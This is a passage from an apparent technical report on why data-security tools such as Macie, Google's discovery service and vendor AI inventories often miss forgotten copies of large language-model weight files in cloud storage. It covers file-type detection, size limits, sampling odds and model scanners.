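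Dividing the size by the number gives a more useful figure than either alone. In a bucket of photographs, the average unreadable object might be 4 MB:

140 GB ÷ 35,000 photographs = 4 MB each

140 GB ÷ 28 shards = 5 GB each

Macie makes its inventory available to other programs, so a short script could divide each bucket's total size by its number of files and list the buckets with the highest averages. The list would also include buckets of long videos, disk images and database backups, but a company that isn't in the film business might still have only a few dozen to check by hand. The method works poorly for a bucket that mixes a few shards of model weights with a million small images, because the images pull the average down.

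Macie doesn't show a breakdown of files by extension. In *can macie be leveraged to find s3 file type distribution*, a question on an AWS help forum, a customer asked for something "more granular than classifiable/not classifiable". AWS suggested running a full scan for sensitive data. The customer replied that this would be costly and that they wanted a complete inventory, including items Macie can't classify. Macie's inventory therefore lacks the file types that Google's profiles provide, though it does include sizes, which Google's profiles omit.

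The count can also miss a model. Macie counts an object as readable if its name has a supported extension, such as `.tar`. If the engineer had left copy E in ordinary storage, Macie would have counted all 980 GB as readable, even though any weight files it reached inside the archive would be of types it can't analyse.

Macie's inventory keeps complete records for at most 10,000 buckets per account. If an account has more, only the most recently created or changed buckets keep complete records, so a forgotten bucket is among the first to lose its own. Few accounts have that many buckets, but those of AI developers may.

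Programs upload large files to S3 in parts. If an upload stops halfway, the parts already sent stay in storage until somebody removes them. They don't appear in a normal listing of the bucket, and Macie can't analyse them, but it includes them in its storage totals by default. A bucket whose total in Macie is much larger than the sum of its listed files may therefore hold most of a weight shard that an engineer thinks failed to upload.

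### Which vendors list a weight format

Netskope, Proofpoint and Zscaler publish lists of the file types their products can read. None of these lists includes safetensors, GGUF, PyTorch, ONNX or any other common format for a language model's weights.

Netskope's list is by far the longest, with several hundred entries. It includes WordStar 2000, a 1980s word processor, and the message history of Yahoo's discontinued chat program. Its closest entry to a weight file is PMML, a text format for describing statistical models such as decision trees. Netskope puts PMML in the category "Word Processor".

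Proofpoint's *Supported File Types* says the product's file support depends on Apache Tika, an open-source program that extracts text from documents. The product may ingest other types of binary file without analysing them. Proofpoint also excludes most programming languages, including Python, so a scan would miss both a checkpoint and the training code stored beside it.

Zscaler lists its file types by extension. The list includes `.dat`, a generic extension for data, so the product might open a file of raw weights with that extension. It would then look for text and find none.

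Microsoft Purview has traditionally focused on office documents and tabular data in formats such as CSV and Parquet. Microsoft adds formats from time to time, so Purview customers should check the current list to see whether it covers model weights.

| Product | Weight formats listed | What happens to a safetensors file |
|---|---|---|
| Google discovery | More than 20 extensions, in "AI Models" | The profile shows the extension, but the service doesn't read the file |
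| Google inspection | None | The service converts it to text and searches it |
| Macie | None | Macie skips it and adds it to a count |
| Netskope DSPM | None, apart from PMML | Not documented |
| Proofpoint DSPM | None | The product may take it in but doesn't analyse it |
| Zscaler DSPM | None | Not documented |

Weight files are missing from these lists because each list names the formats from which a product can extract text or descriptive details, and a weight file has very little of either. Palo Alto Networks does list safetensors, PyTorch, ONNX and many other formats as supported by its separate scanner for AI models.

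### Searching for the text files beside the weights

All the products in the table can read JSON files, which gives their customers another way to find a model. They can search for the index to its shards, `model.safetensors.index.json`. For copy A, it would contain hundreds of lines with shard names in them. A custom pattern for those names would match every one:

`model-\d{5}-of-\d{5}\.safetensors`

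The index usually also gives the total size of the weights, so anyone who opens it can see that it describes a 140 GB model. The tool needs no new file format for this and only has to read a file of a few dozen kilobytes.

But an index is only evidence that a model was once nearby. An engineer may have deleted the shards and left the index, or copied the shards without the index. Copy F has no index because it is a single file. In copy C, the download cache on a detached volume, the index file is named with a hash, and only a link to it has the readable name. The pattern would also find every public model the researchers had downloaded. Even so, the pattern is probably the cheapest addition a company could make to a DSPM tool it already owns.

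### Signature databases

Programs that identify a file from its contents avoid the problem of misleading names. The oldest is the signature-based `file` command, from Bell Labs in the early 1970s. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) compares it with two similar programs, `trid` and `exiftool`, and a program that recognises programming languages, using 1.2 million files of 113 types.

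They scored each program by F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given type, precision is the share of files labeled as that type that the program labeled correctly. Recall, as before, is the share of files of that type that the program finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that labels only half the PDFs as PDFs, but never mislabels anything else as one, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5:

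2 × 1 × 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67, or 67 per cent

A program that finds every PDF but is wrong half the time when it applies the label has the same F1 score as one that finds only half the PDFs but is never wrong when it applies the label. The two may be equally annoying in a privacy scan, but the one that misses nothing is much better for finding forgotten weights.

On the types it supports, `file` scored highest in the mode that reports standard internet type names, with an average F1 of 88 per cent. It scored 96 per cent on binary formats and 68 per cent on text. Signatures suit binary formats better because these usually begin with fixed bytes, while scripts in different programming languages can look much alike. In one example, `file` recognised a line of JavaScript only after the researchers removed the spaces around an equals sign.

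Zip archives were a weak point even among binary formats, with scores of 56 per cent for plain zip files and 64 per cent for Java programs. Current PyTorch files also use the zip format, so a tool that struggles to tell a Java program from other archives may well have the same trouble with a model.

Customers can add their own entries to the `file` database. For safetensors, which has no signature, this entry tests the structure instead:

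`4 belong 0`
`>8 byte 0x7b`
`>>9 search/4096 data_offsets Safetensors model weights`

The first line checks for the four zero bytes at the end of the header length, counting positions from 0. The second checks for the opening brace, and the third looks for the `data_offsets` label in the next 4,096 bytes. A file whose header starts with very long notes could fail the last check. Some existing software may already recognize safetensors files. *ml file formats*, a list of formats used in AI, puts PolyFile, a Python version of the engine behind `file`, next to safetensors, apparently as a program that can handle the format.

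### Magika, a detector that learns from examples

Writing signatures by hand takes expertise, and the results break easily. Fratantonio and colleagues, who work at Google, trained a small neural network to do the job instead. They called it Magika and trained it on 24 million files from the code-sharing site GitHub and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. It identifies a file in four steps:

1. It removes any blank space from both ends of the file and takes 512 bytes from the beginning, 512 from the exact middle and 512 from the end.
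2. The network turns these 1,536 bytes into a probability for each type it knows.
3. Magika compares each probability with a threshold for that type. The researchers chose each threshold to keep precision at 99 per cent.
4. It reports the most probable type that passes. If none does, it reports only generic text or "unknown".

Magika's average F1 was 99 per cent on the same 1.2 million test files, none of which were in its training data. It scored 99 per cent on plain zip archives and 98 per cent on Java programs. It took about 6 milliseconds per file on a single processor, compared with less than 1 for `file`. It reads the same amount regardless of file size, which is a great advantage with 5 GB shards.

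Magika ignores file names, so it could in principle identify the hash-named files in copy C. The first 512 bytes of a shard would normally contain the length, the opening brace and the descriptions of several tensors, which is more than enough for a network that has learned the format to recognize it.

None of the 113 file types that the tested network had learned was a weight format, so its score of 99 per cent measures how well the method works on documents, programs and images, not on models. The best result for an unfamiliar format is "unknown". Magika learned to give that answer from files of random bytes, on which it scored 94 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for `file` in its default mode. A large file of raw weights with no header looks much like random bytes, so Magika would probably label it unknown too.

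Magika 1.0, released in November 2025, recognises more than 200 file types. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) names PyTorch, ONNX, NumPy and HDF5 among the additions but mentions neither safetensors nor GGUF. Copies A, C and D are in safetensors and copy F is in GGUF, so the named additions would not help identify them. They might help with copy E if its checkpoint files are in PyTorch format and somebody unpacked it first.

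No technical obstacle prevents Google from adding safetensors and GGUF. Google had to generate artificial examples of some rare types for version 1.0, but anyone can download thousands of real files in these two formats, and Google invites users to propose new types. Later versions may differ, and new versions may bring breaking changes, according to the docs.rs page for *magika 1.1.0*, a later release of the software library. A company should test the exact version it plans to use on one known file of each format, including both old and new PyTorch files.

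Google already uses Magika to check hundreds of billions of files a week in Gmail and Google Drive, according to Fratantonio and colleagues. They do not name Sensitive Data Protection as a user. If Google did connect Magika to Sensitive Data Protection, discovery could sort files by their contents instead of relying on the extension an engineer chose.

Even a detector that had learned the weight formats would raise many false alarms in a real company, because weight files are so rare. The test set had about 10,000 files of each type. A precision and recall of 99 per cent for one type would mean that Magika gave that label by mistake to about 100 of the 1.12 million other files, or roughly 1 in 11,000. In a company with 100 million files, the same error rate would produce about 9,000 false alarms, alongside 113 of the 114 real weight files:

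113 ÷ (113 + 9,000) ≈ 1.2 per cent precision

But most of the false alarms would be small files, while every weight file in the six copies is larger than 1 GB. Looking only at the large files with that label would remove nearly all the false alarms and keep the models.

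## How size limits and sampling exclude large files

A weight file's size helps a person tell it apart from false alarms, but it also makes a DSPM tool less likely to open the file. Reading data costs money and takes time, so some tools skip files above a certain size, and many read only a sample of the rest. Size limits and sampling work well for finding customer records but badly for finding models.

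### What it costs to read everything

Macie charges $1 for each gigabyte it inspects in Northern Virginia, according to AWS's *Pricing overview*. That is already a fifth of the old price, which Amazon cut by 80 per cent in 2020. Google Cloud's *Sensitive Data Protection pricing* gives $1 per gibibyte (about 7 per cent more than a gigabyte) for the first 50 tebibytes a month and $0.75 for the next 450. Copy E, the invented company's packed training checkpoint, would therefore cost close to $1,000 to read in full:

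980 GB × $1 = $980

Reading all six forgotten copies would cost $1,580, which is very little compared with the cost of training the model. But the company doesn't know where the copies are, so it would have to read everything else as well. If it stores 10 petabytes, the bill before any volume discount would be:

10,000,000 GB × $1 = $10 million

Scanning large amounts of data also takes a long time. A machine that reads 1 GB per second would need about 116 days to read 10 petabytes. More machines would finish sooner, but they cost money. To prevent unexpected bills, AWS by default limits the scanning jobs that customers set up in Macie to 5 TB per account per month. When an account reaches this quota, its jobs pause until the next month or until the customer raises the limit.

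A single store can also hold tens of billions of objects, many of them nearly identical in structure, according to *How Modern Data Security Discovers Sensitive Data at Cloud Scale* (2026) by Sentra, a DSPM vendor. Sentra argues that reading each one raises costs and delays the first useful results without revealing much more.

Macie charges only for file types it supports. It would not open copy A, the 28 safetensors shards in a bucket, so scanning that copy would cost nothing. A surprisingly small bill for a very large bucket suggests that Macie could not read most of its contents.

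### Limits on file size

Proofpoint's *SaaS Scan Error Codes* gives a limit of 50 MB per file for scans of SaaS (software as a service) applications, online services such as Google Drive that a company uses but does not run itself. Palo Alto Networks' *Supported File Types for Scanning Assets* gives a limit of 25 MB, also for SaaS applications. Few contracts or spreadsheets are that large, but nearly every useful language model is. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a 50 MB file has room for only 100 million parameters:

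50,000,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 4 bits = 100,000,000

The invented company's model has 700 times as many.

Neither document gives a limit for buckets or disk volumes, where forgotten weights are more likely to be. The limits there may be higher because a scanner running inside the customer's cloud does not have to download each file from another company's service. A buyer should ask the vendor for these limits and then test them with a 5 GB file.

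Limits like these partly protect the software that extracts text. Proofpoint warns that PDFs and compressed files can expand beyond 50 MB during extraction and cause it to fail. A program that only identifies a file's type avoids this problem because it doesn't have to extract anything.

Macie's size limit depends on the file type. *AWS Amazon Macie Service Limits*, a list from the independent training site AWS Fundamentals, gives 512 MB for Word and Excel files, about 1 GB for PDFs, 8 GB for zip and gzip archives, and 20 GB for tar archives and text. Customers cannot raise these limits. Copy E is 49 times the tar limit, so Macie would skip it even if somebody restored it from archive storage.

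Macie also has a 10 GB limit on the data it extracts from an archive, which could cause it to miss a much smaller model. Suppose an engineer packs a 14 GB model into a tar archive as three shards and the JSON index that lists them. The archive is under 20 GB, so Macie would open it. Macie can't analyse the shards, but a custom pattern for shard names would match the index. If the files are archived in alphabetical order, however, `model.safetensors.index.json` comes after `model-00003-of-00003.safetensors`, 14 GB into the archive. If Macie stops after 10 GB, it will not reach the index.

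Vendors can raise their size limits when they have a reason to. In September 2025, AWS raised the maximum file size for GuardDuty's S3 malware scanner from 5 GB to 100 GB (AWS, *Malware Protection for S3 Expands File Size and Archive Scanning Limits*, 2025). Copy F, the 40 GB compressed model, would have exceeded the old limit but would fall well within the new one. Malware can be in a file of any size, so customers had a reason to want a higher limit. DSPM vendors have less reason to raise theirs while their customers are looking for names and card numbers.

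Customers can also set their own limits. AWS's *How to use Amazon Macie to reduce the cost of discovering sensitive data* suggests excluding files from a job by extension or size. Excluding everything over 1 GB would save money on a privacy scan, but the scan would then skip all 114 weight files.

The order of a tool's checks matters as much as its size limit. A tool that checks size first skips an oversized shard without identifying its file type. If it checked the type first, it could report a safetensors file that was too large to scan, which would give security staff enough information to investigate.

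### Whether a skipped file leaves a trace

Proofpoint marks each oversized file in a SaaS application with the code SIZE_ABOVE_THRESHOLD. A customer that can filter its results by that code has a list of every file over 50 MB, which is a good place to start looking for weights. Palo Alto Networks says its product will not scan files over the limit but does not say whether the product records them.

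Macie leaves different traces depending on why it did not read a file.

| Why Macie did not read the file | What the customer can see |
|---|---|
| It does not support the type or storage class | The file adds to the bucket's count of unreadable objects |
| The file is over the limit for its type | The file has the status "Skipped" and the bucket shows an error |
| The automatic scan did not choose the file as a sample | No record of the file |

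AWS's *Assessing automated sensitive data discovery coverage* lists "Invalid content" as the error for both files over the size limit and corrupted files. AWS advises the customer to download the file and check it. Few people would download a 980 GB archive that might be corrupted, although the first few kilobytes would show the name of the first file inside.

The error is also easy to overlook. AWS labels a bucket "Classification error" only while Macie has failed to analyse anything in it. If copy E shared a bucket with a short text file of notes, Macie could analyse the notes, find nothing sensitive and remove the label, so the bucket would look safer even though copy E had still not been analysed.

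Macie keeps more detailed records, one for each object that it analyses or tries to analyse, including failures, according to AWS's *Storing and retaining sensitive data discovery results*. It stores them for 90 days, but customers can read them only after setting up a bucket to receive them. Unsupported formats are among the failures that produce a record, so a job on copy A's bucket should produce 28 records, each for a named shard. Automatic scans never select unsupported files, so they would probably produce none.

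### Sampling a share of the files

Netskope lets customers choose what percentage of the files in a bucket each scan samples, and AWS offers a similar setting for Macie jobs, which then pick files at random. How well sampling works for weights depends mainly on how many files contain the model.

Suppose a tool reads a random share p of the files and the model consists of k files. The chance that the tool passes over any one file is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes over all k is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that it reads at least one is therefore:

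1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For copy A, with 28 shards and a sampling rate of 1 per cent, this is:

1 − 0.99²⁸ ≈ 25 per cent

| Copy | Files | 1% sample | 5% sample | 10% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shards in a bucket | 28 | 25% | 76% | 95% |
| E, if somebody unpacked it into 512 files | 512 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| E, packed in one archive | 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| F, compressed model | 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

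Packing copy E into one archive reduces the chance that the tool reads any of it from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Copy F, the easiest of the six to steal and run, also has a 1 per cent chance because it is a single file. These percentages are upper limits on the chance of detection, because the tool must also recognise what it reads. If the tool has a size limit below 5 GB and applies it before checking the file type, every figure for copies A and F falls to zero.

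The same formula explains why sampling suits a search for personal data. If 1,000 of the 100,000 files in a bucket contain customer details, a 1 per cent sample is almost certain to include at least one of them:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996 per cent

AWS points out that a security team can decide to fix a bucket once it knows the bucket contains card numbers, without finding every one. A sample that includes one file with card numbers is therefore often enough. A model, however, may be the only file of its kind in the bucket, so a sample of the other files reveals nothing about it.

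Repeating the scan helps only slowly. If a tool took a new 1 per cent sample every month, the chance of reading copy F would be about 11 per cent after a year, and it would take nearly 25 years to reach 95 per cent. A tool that remembers what it has read and moves on to other files will do better. Netskope takes this approach with Google buckets, but it retrieves at most 1,000 files per scan even at a sampling rate of 100 per cent, and leaves the rest for later scans. In a bucket with a million files, a daily scan would need almost three years to reach them all:

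1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 days

### Sampling part of each file

A tool can also open every file and read only part of it. Google Cloud says its inspection service lets customers set a maximum number of bytes or percentage to read from each file. Customers also choose whether the sample starts at the top of the file or at a random position.

For weight files, the starting position matters far more than the amount. Each shard of copy A has a header of about 3 KB, followed by 5 GB of numbers. A sample from the top includes the header even if it is only 4 KB long. A sample from a random position includes some of the header only if it happens to start within the first 3 KB:

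3,000 ÷ 5,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.7 million

Taking a larger random sample would hardly help to capture the header of a safetensors file, because the file has only one, at the beginning. A larger sample does help in Google Cloud's example of an Avro file (a format for large data tables), which has 50 KB headers in front of 2 MB blocks of data. Because the headers recur throughout, a 2.05 MB sample from anywhere in that file is likely to include one.

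Google Cloud also warns that too small a sample can make the service treat a structured file as binary, which lowers detection quality. This should not affect a search for weights, because the service treats safetensors files as binary anyway.

Google's automatic discovery service gives customers less control. It determines how much to read in each bucket and file, and in most cases it reads no more than 30 GB from an S3 bucket, according to Google Cloud's *Sensitive data discovery for Amazon S3*. In a 10 TB bucket, that is 0.3 per cent of the data. The service does not open files that Google recognises as AI models.

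### Sampling from groups of similar files

Instead of choosing files at random, some tools first sort them into groups. Sentra describes the method for object storage in three steps:

1. The tool lists the objects and looks for patterns in their paths and names, without opening them.
2. It groups objects that seem to belong together, such as a year of daily logs from one application.
3. It reads a few files from each group and assumes that the others are similar.

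Grouping files with similar names works better than random sampling for copy A. The names of its 28 shards differ only in their numbers, so a tool would probably put them in one group and read at least one. The model would then have the same chance of detection whether it had 28 shards or 500.

Files with uninformative names are harder to group. The container-image program Distribution names every layer `data`, so a bucket of 10,000 layers looks like one group of similar files, even if one contains a model and the rest contain ordinary software. A tool that read ten of them would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading the one with the model. Sentra says its sampling takes file size and format into account, which could make an unusually large layer stand out. Customers can also adjust the groups or switch sampling off for a particular store, which would make sense for a developer's test account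 like the one that holds copy F.

Macie's automatic scans also group files by bucket, folder, storage class, extension and date of last change. AWS gives priority to recently created or changed files, so a checkpoint unchanged for two years would be near the end of the queue even if Macie supported its format. Macie does not reread unchanged files, so if a company adds a custom pattern for shard names today, the automatic scans may not apply it to an index file that Macie read last month. Running a separate job on the bucket would be safer.

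Some vendors reject sampling. In *Discovering Your Data*, Sullivan (2025) argues that any assurance is speculative unless the tool has inspected every file. Sullivan works for Concentric AI, which competes with vendors that sample, so this is partly a sales argument. But AWS concedes that no single sample is guaranteed to be conclusive, and the objection is stronger for model weights than for customer records because one file can hold a whole model. A tool can, however, inspect every file without reading all of its contents.

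### Reading the start of every file

Cloud storage lets programs request a chosen range of bytes, so a scanner can read the first 4 KB of a 5 GB shard, which is enough to identify it, and leave the rest. If somebody restored copy E and unpacked it into 512 files, reading the start of each would take about 2 MB:

512 × 4 KB ≈ 2 MB

At $1 per gigabyte, that would cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with $980 for the whole checkpoint. Amazon also charges for each request. Toor, an executive at the storage company Cloudian, lists the price for standard S3 storage in the eastern United States as $0.0004 per 1,000 read requests, so 512 requests would add about a fiftieth of a cent.

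The program could also leave the archive packed, because a 4 KB read starting at each file's 512-byte name block would include the first 3.5 KB of the file.

The method is also affordable for the whole company. If its 10 petabytes are in 100 million files, the requests would cost:

100,000,000 ÷ 1,000 × $0.0004 = $40

Listing the files first would add about 50 cents, assuming 1,000 names per request and the price Toor gives of $0.005 per 1,000 requests. The program would read about 400 GB in all. Even if a vendor charged its usual $1 per gigabyte, the total would be about $440 rather than $10 million.

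A header check avoids the size limit because it takes the same amount of computation for a file of any size. It also avoids the sampling problem because it takes little enough computation to run on every file. The share p is then 1, and the formula gives 100 per cent for a single GGUF file as well as for 28 shards.

The listing includes file sizes, so the program could save more by checking only files over 1 GB. Ten petabytes can hold at most 10 million of those, and reading the start of each would cost no more than $4 in requests. But this shortcut would miss the array stores that split a model into thousands of 4 MB pieces, so a company that trains with JAX should look separately for the folders that hold these stores.

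A header check still misses files of raw numbers, models deep inside compressed container layers, and anything in Deep Archive. For those, the company has to rely on the names and sizes in the listing. A single 980 GB object is worth asking about, whatever its name.

Google's inspection service comes closest to offering this check among the DSPM products described so far. A customer can set a small byte limit, sample each file from the top and search for `data_offsets` and `general.architecture`. Inspecting a 5 GB shard this way would cost about the same as inspecting the start of a one-page memo.

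## Whether tools made for AI models fill the gap

A company whose DSPM tool recognises no weight formats might turn to products designed for AI models. AI security posture management (AI-SPM) software lists the models, training data and endpoints (addresses where other programs send requests to a running model) in a company's cloud accounts. Model scanners open weight files and look for malicious code. Most AI-SPM inventories start from models that somebody is using, and a model scanner normally needs a person or another program to give it a file. The two together may therefore miss forgotten copies, although in theory AI-SPM could find the files for a scanner to recognise.

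### Where an AI-SPM inventory comes from

Wiz says it coined the term AI-SPM, and its *AI Security Posture Management (AI-SPM)* lists exposed model weights among the risks that such products address. A product can build its inventory from the cloud provider's records, the AI software on the company's machines, or the weight files themselves. Only a search for the files will reliably find a forgotten copy, because no service is running it and there may be no AI software stored with it.

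The easiest way to find models is through the provider's records. Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI run models for customers and keep a record of each one. Prisma Cloud's *AI-SPM Supported Assets* lists four types of entry from these services, plus "unmanaged AI models", which customers run themselves.

AWS added an AI inventory to Security Hub, its dashboard for security problems, on July 14, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In a trial by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, the inventory listed 11 items: ten profiles for calling models on Bedrock and one security policy (*I Tried Automatically Detecting AI Assets*, 2026). The models belonged to Anthropic and Amazon, so none of the items was a weight file in Classmethod's storage. Classmethod had not turned on scanning of its machines, so the trial did not test whether AWS can find weight files there.

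Provider records don't cover the models that companies run themselves. Wiz studied hundreds of thousands of cloud environments in 2025 and found self-hosted AI software in 90 per cent of them and self-hosted models at 63 per cent of organisations, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. If both figures describe the same companies, at least 27 per cent had AI software but no model that Wiz detected. AI software is therefore an unreliable sign of weights, and weights can also exist without it, since a storage bucket can hold a complete model and no programs.

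Several inventories nevertheless rely on detecting software. According to Wiz's *AI Security*, the company's product discovers "AI services, technologies, and SDKs" (programmers' toolkits). Palo Alto Networks' *Dissecting Shadow AI to Illuminate Hidden Footprints in Your Workloads* announced that Cortex would also list AI packages on running machines. Alibaba Cloud is unusual in showing AI components on its pages for snapshots and machine images, since most scanners ignore stored snapshots. But it gives each component's version and package path, so it is probably listing software. Copy D, the snapshot of the invented company's download cache, may contain no software.

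Palo Alto Networks also has a feature for "forgotten" models. According to its *Don't Let Inactive AI Models Linger* (2025), Cortex reads cloud logs to count how often programs have called each model and flags any with no activity for 30 days. This would find a test endpoint that a developer left running, but not a weight file that never had an endpoint, because there would be no calls to count. Cleaning up an inactive model can also create a forgotten copy if an engineer deletes the machine but leaves its disk volume behind.

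Other vendors also describe their inventories mainly in terms of models in use. In *Seeing AI Clearly*, Wiz promises a view of "every model in use", and Microsoft says Defender for Cloud identifies the AI workloads and models running in a customer's environment. Orca Security says its product inventories AI data stores, model registries and the settings of training pipelines. On a Korean product page, *클라우드에 AI 워크로드를 식별하고 보안을 유지*, Tenable promises to discover AI workloads across machines, containers, data stores and model repositories. Neither Orca nor Tenable names a weight format in these descriptions or explains how it would find a weight file that no program uses.

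### Products that look for weight files

AWS gives the most detail about how it looks for weight files. Amazon Inspector, its service for finding vulnerable software, can list the programs and other components on a machine in a software bill of materials (SBOM). According to AWS's *Amazon Inspector SBOM Generator comprehensive ecosystem collection*, the list can include files ending in `.gguf`, `.safetensors`, `.onnx`, `.pt`, `.pth` or `.h5`.

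On Linux and macOS, the SBOM Generator looks for these files in ten folders under a user's home directory, including `~/.cache/llama.cpp` and `~/ComfyUI/models`. These are the default folders of programs that people often use to run models on their own computers. A training team is more likely to save its work in a folder such as `/data/checkpoints`, which is not on the list.

The generator has a separate method for Hugging Face's download cache, where the large files have hashes for names. It appears to take the model's name from the folder, as in `models--MiniMaxAI--MiniMax-M2.5`. A company that keeps private models on Hugging Face could likewise search its disks for folder names that begin with `models--` followed by its organisation's name. AWS's method does not support models that an engineer has downloaded to a chosen folder with the `--local-dir` option.

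The generator's file size limit may also cause it to miss weight files. AWS warns that it can find a MongoDB database program larger than 200 MB only if the limit allows it. AWS does not say whether the limit also applies to weight files, which the generator identifies by extension and does not need to read. A test with a 5 GB shard would show whether the search finds large weight files.

Security Hub uses the SBOMs to find self-hosted models, but AWS's *AI Inventory in Security Hub* describes several further restrictions:

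- It covers only rented machines and the container images in Amazon's own image store.
- It lists Hugging Face and Ollama models from their default caches and from any extra folders that the customer has set up.
- It shows a model only when other evidence, such as software for running it, raises confidence above a threshold.

The threshold reduces false alarms, but it could also hide a forgotten copy on a machine that no longer runs models. The company's own model could also be in the SBOM but missing from the inventory, because Security Hub identifies each model by a package address, such as `pkg:huggingface/meta-llama/llama-3-8b`, and the generator creates no such address for a weight file that it finds only by extension. Even if the model were in the inventory, it would raise no alert, because Security Hub does not yet produce findings for self-hosted models.

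Inspector can scan machines without installing software on them, but according to AWS's *Scanning Amazon EC2 instances with Amazon Inspector*, this method only works on machines with fewer than eight attached volumes that hold no more than 1,200 GB in total. A machine with one 4 TB volume for checkpoints would be too large. Inspector makes new snapshots of attached volumes and deletes them after the scan, so it doesn't read detached volumes or old snapshots.

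In Inspector's older scan mode, each account can add five folders to the search and an organisation's administrator can add ten, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector deep inspection for Linux-based Amazon EC2 instances*. That mode skips network drives and S3 buckets mounted as folders. Security Hub's inventory needs the newer mode to use software installed on the machine, and that mode may have different limits.

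Based on its documentation, AWS's inventory would find none of the six forgotten copies, because none is in a container image or on a disk attached to a machine. Inspector might have found the cache on copy C's volume while the volume was still attached to a machine, so the inventory could help a company deal with a copy before forgetting about it.

Three other vendors say they look for model files in more places but explain less about how. Prisma Cloud identifies them on virtual machines in the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. Zscaler's *Hidden Cost of Open Source AI* says its AI-SPM product scans virtual machines and storage for models. BigID, a DSPM vendor, says its product detects files associated with AI models in S3 buckets, file stores and databases. BigID's *Eliminate Blind Spots in Your AI Data Security* extends the claim to customers' on-premises storage.

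| Vendor | Where it looks for model files | Formats or frameworks it names |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Certain folders on machines, and container images | GGUF, safetensors, ONNX, PyTorch, Keras/HDF5 |
| Prisma Cloud | Virtual machines | None, though it names Hugging Face as a source |
| Zscaler | Virtual machines and storage | Pickle, PyTorch, Keras, ONNX |
| BigID | Buckets, file stores and databases | PyTorch and TensorFlow, as examples |

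BigID's claim is the closest match for forgotten weights, because it covers buckets and doesn't require a model to be running. If its product also recognises safetensors and GGUF, it could find copies A and F. BigID names PyTorch and TensorFlow, but these are frameworks whose models people save in several formats, so the names don't show whether the product recognises those two. BigID gives no test results, file size limits or sampling rates for the feature.

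Zscaler describes a demonstration in which its researchers hid malicious code in the weight file of DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, a small public model. The code stole the cloud credentials of the machine that loaded the file. Zscaler explains how its product would have identified the deployed model and examined `pytorch_model.bin`, a 2.69 GB file. The example is useful because Google's discovery service would class that file as an executable. But the model was in use, and Zscaler does not report a test on unused copies.

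### What model scanners can recognise

Companies use model scanners because a pickle file can run harmful code on the machine that loads it. Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) describe this danger for anyone who downloads models from public collections. Their scanner extracts features from a pickle's instructions without running them, then uses machine learning to classify the file as malicious or benign.

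Scanners made for AI models have to identify a file's format before they can examine its contents, so their vendors have built the format recognition that DSPM tools lack. The formats listed for Prisma AIRS, Palo Alto Networks' AI security product, include safetensors and its index files, GGUF, ONNX, NumPy, many versions of PyTorch, Nvidia's TensorRT, and Flax, a library for models built with Google's JAX. The list does not include PyTorch's distributed checkpoints or Zarr array stores, so Prisma AIRS may be less able to recognise an unfinished training run than a finished model.

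Customers have to give Prisma AIRS the location of each model. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Scan a Model from Object Storage*, a customer supplies an address, such as one beginning `s3://`, and the software downloads the model and queues it for scanning. The company's *Local Scan AI Models Directly from Cloud Storages* describes this as a way to avoid downloading large files by hand. It saves work for a team that knows where its models are, but it doesn't help a team find copy A, because the team would already need to know the address.

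Microsoft's scanner starts from a register of models. Microsoft's *AI model security (Preview)* describes a weekly scan of models that customers have registered in Azure Machine Learning, its service for building and running them. The supported formats include safetensors and GGUF, but each file can be no larger than 10 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, that is enough for about 20 billion parameters:

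10,000,000,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 4 bits = 20 billion

The shards of copy A would be small enough, but copy F, the 40 GB compressed model, would be too large. The service also excludes workspaces that use a private link, a connection that keeps traffic off the public internet. Companies with valuable weights are among the most likely to use private links.

JFrog's scanner, Xray, searches more widely, but only within Artifactory, JFrog's store for software components. It analyses model files there, and JFrog lists 24 supported file extensions, including `.safetensors`, `.gguf` and `.bin`. When Xray looks for malicious code, it identifies file types by both header and extension, according to JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*. Xray could find a forgotten model in Artifactory, but none of the six copies is stored there.

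Prisma AIRS scans models for malware and reports whether each one passes or fails the customer's rules. A clean copy of the company's own model would normally pass, even in a bucket that hundreds of people can read. To find forgotten copies, the company would have to treat every recognised weight file as a finding, including those that passed.

### What it would take to join them

A combined product could use a DSPM tool's list of files to direct the model scanner. It would have to do five things:

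1. List every file in every connected store, including old versions, detached volumes and snapshots.
2. Read the start of each file and check for the weight formats.
3. Send the likely weight files to the model scanner for a closer look.
4. Compare them with public models and set aside any that match.
5. Report the rest as sensitive data, with their size, location and a list of who can read them.

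The header check has to come before the model scanner, or the scanner would have far too much to download. At 1 GB per second, downloading the invented company's 10 petabytes would take about 116 days. If the header check reduced them to 500 files of 5 GB each, the download would take less than an hour:

500 × 5 GB ÷ 1 GB per second = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

Each download also makes another copy of the weights on the scanning machine, and the company would have to make sure the software deletes it. A program that reads only the headers avoids this problem. According to AIsbom's *AI BOM & Supply Chain Transparency*, its tool already does this for safetensors and GGUF files, either over the web or from a local disk. The tool needs the address of each file, but a script could supply the addresses from a bucket listing.

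The larger vendors argue that their platforms already combine these functions. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security Posture Management* says that Cortex's AI-SPM works natively with its data classification and DSPM engines. Orca Security says a single view saves security teams from switching between tools and reconciling partial data. Tenable's *Harden Your Cloud Security Posture* argues that separate DSPM and AI-SPM products can reveal data and models but cannot stop a thief who exploits a weakness elsewhere in the cloud. Wiz says AI workloads involve both cloud infrastructure and sensitive data, so a company needs its tools for all three to work together.

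Much of this argument is sound. Unlike a model scanner alone, a platform that can already read a company's disks and buckets could show who can open a forgotten copy and whether the bucket is public. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Why Self-Managed AI Models Are Blind Spots* (2025), Cortex already retrieves details of public models from Hugging Face. These details could help it tell public models from private ones.

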